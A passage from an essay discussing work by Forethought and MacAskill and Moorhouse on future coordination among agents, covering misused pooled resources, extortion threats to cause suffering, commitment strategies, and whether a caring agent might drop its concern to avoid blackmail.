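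Coordination also doesn't guarantee that agents will use their resources well. Forethought mentions that people might pool resources to punish wrongdoers excessively or to keep large parts of space as nature preserves. It counts the preserves as having no value, but if they contained wild animals like those on Earth, this coordination could produce suffering. And if people always devote a fixed fraction of their resources to shared goods, as many seem to do now, an agreement that gets them more of those goods for the same resources won't lead them to contribute more.

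### Threats

The ability to bargain also makes blackmail possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Bob, who cares a lot about animal mistreatment, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources for purposes he considers worthless.

Suppose Alice threatens to make animals suffer unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Carrying out the threat would take 1 unit of her resources, and Bob would give up to 1,000 units to prevent it, so she could demand 500. If Bob agrees, he has less left for relieving other suffering. If he refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she harms animals she would have had no reason to harm if Bob had not cared about them. Bob could commit to never giving in, which would make threats pointless if Alice knew and believed it in time. But if she had already committed to punishing any refusal,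 his commitment would not save the animals.

Such threats could do enormous damage even if agents rarely carried them out. If a unit of resources could produce as much suffering as flourishing, and suffering counted a hundred times as much, threats carried out with 1 percent of all resources would cancel the flourishing produced with the other 99 percent. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people with the right values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if no one carried out a threat. They aren't sure that a legal system able to prevent this would be stable or acceptable to everyone. There is little public research on the problem, partly because studying threats openly could make them more likely.

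Threats to cause suffering work only on agents that care about it, which would give indifferent agents another advantage. A caring agent might consider deleting its concern so that others would have no reason to blackmail it by threatening animals. By its own values, this would be worth doing only if the threats it prevented would have caused more suffering than the agent could have relieved by continuing to care.
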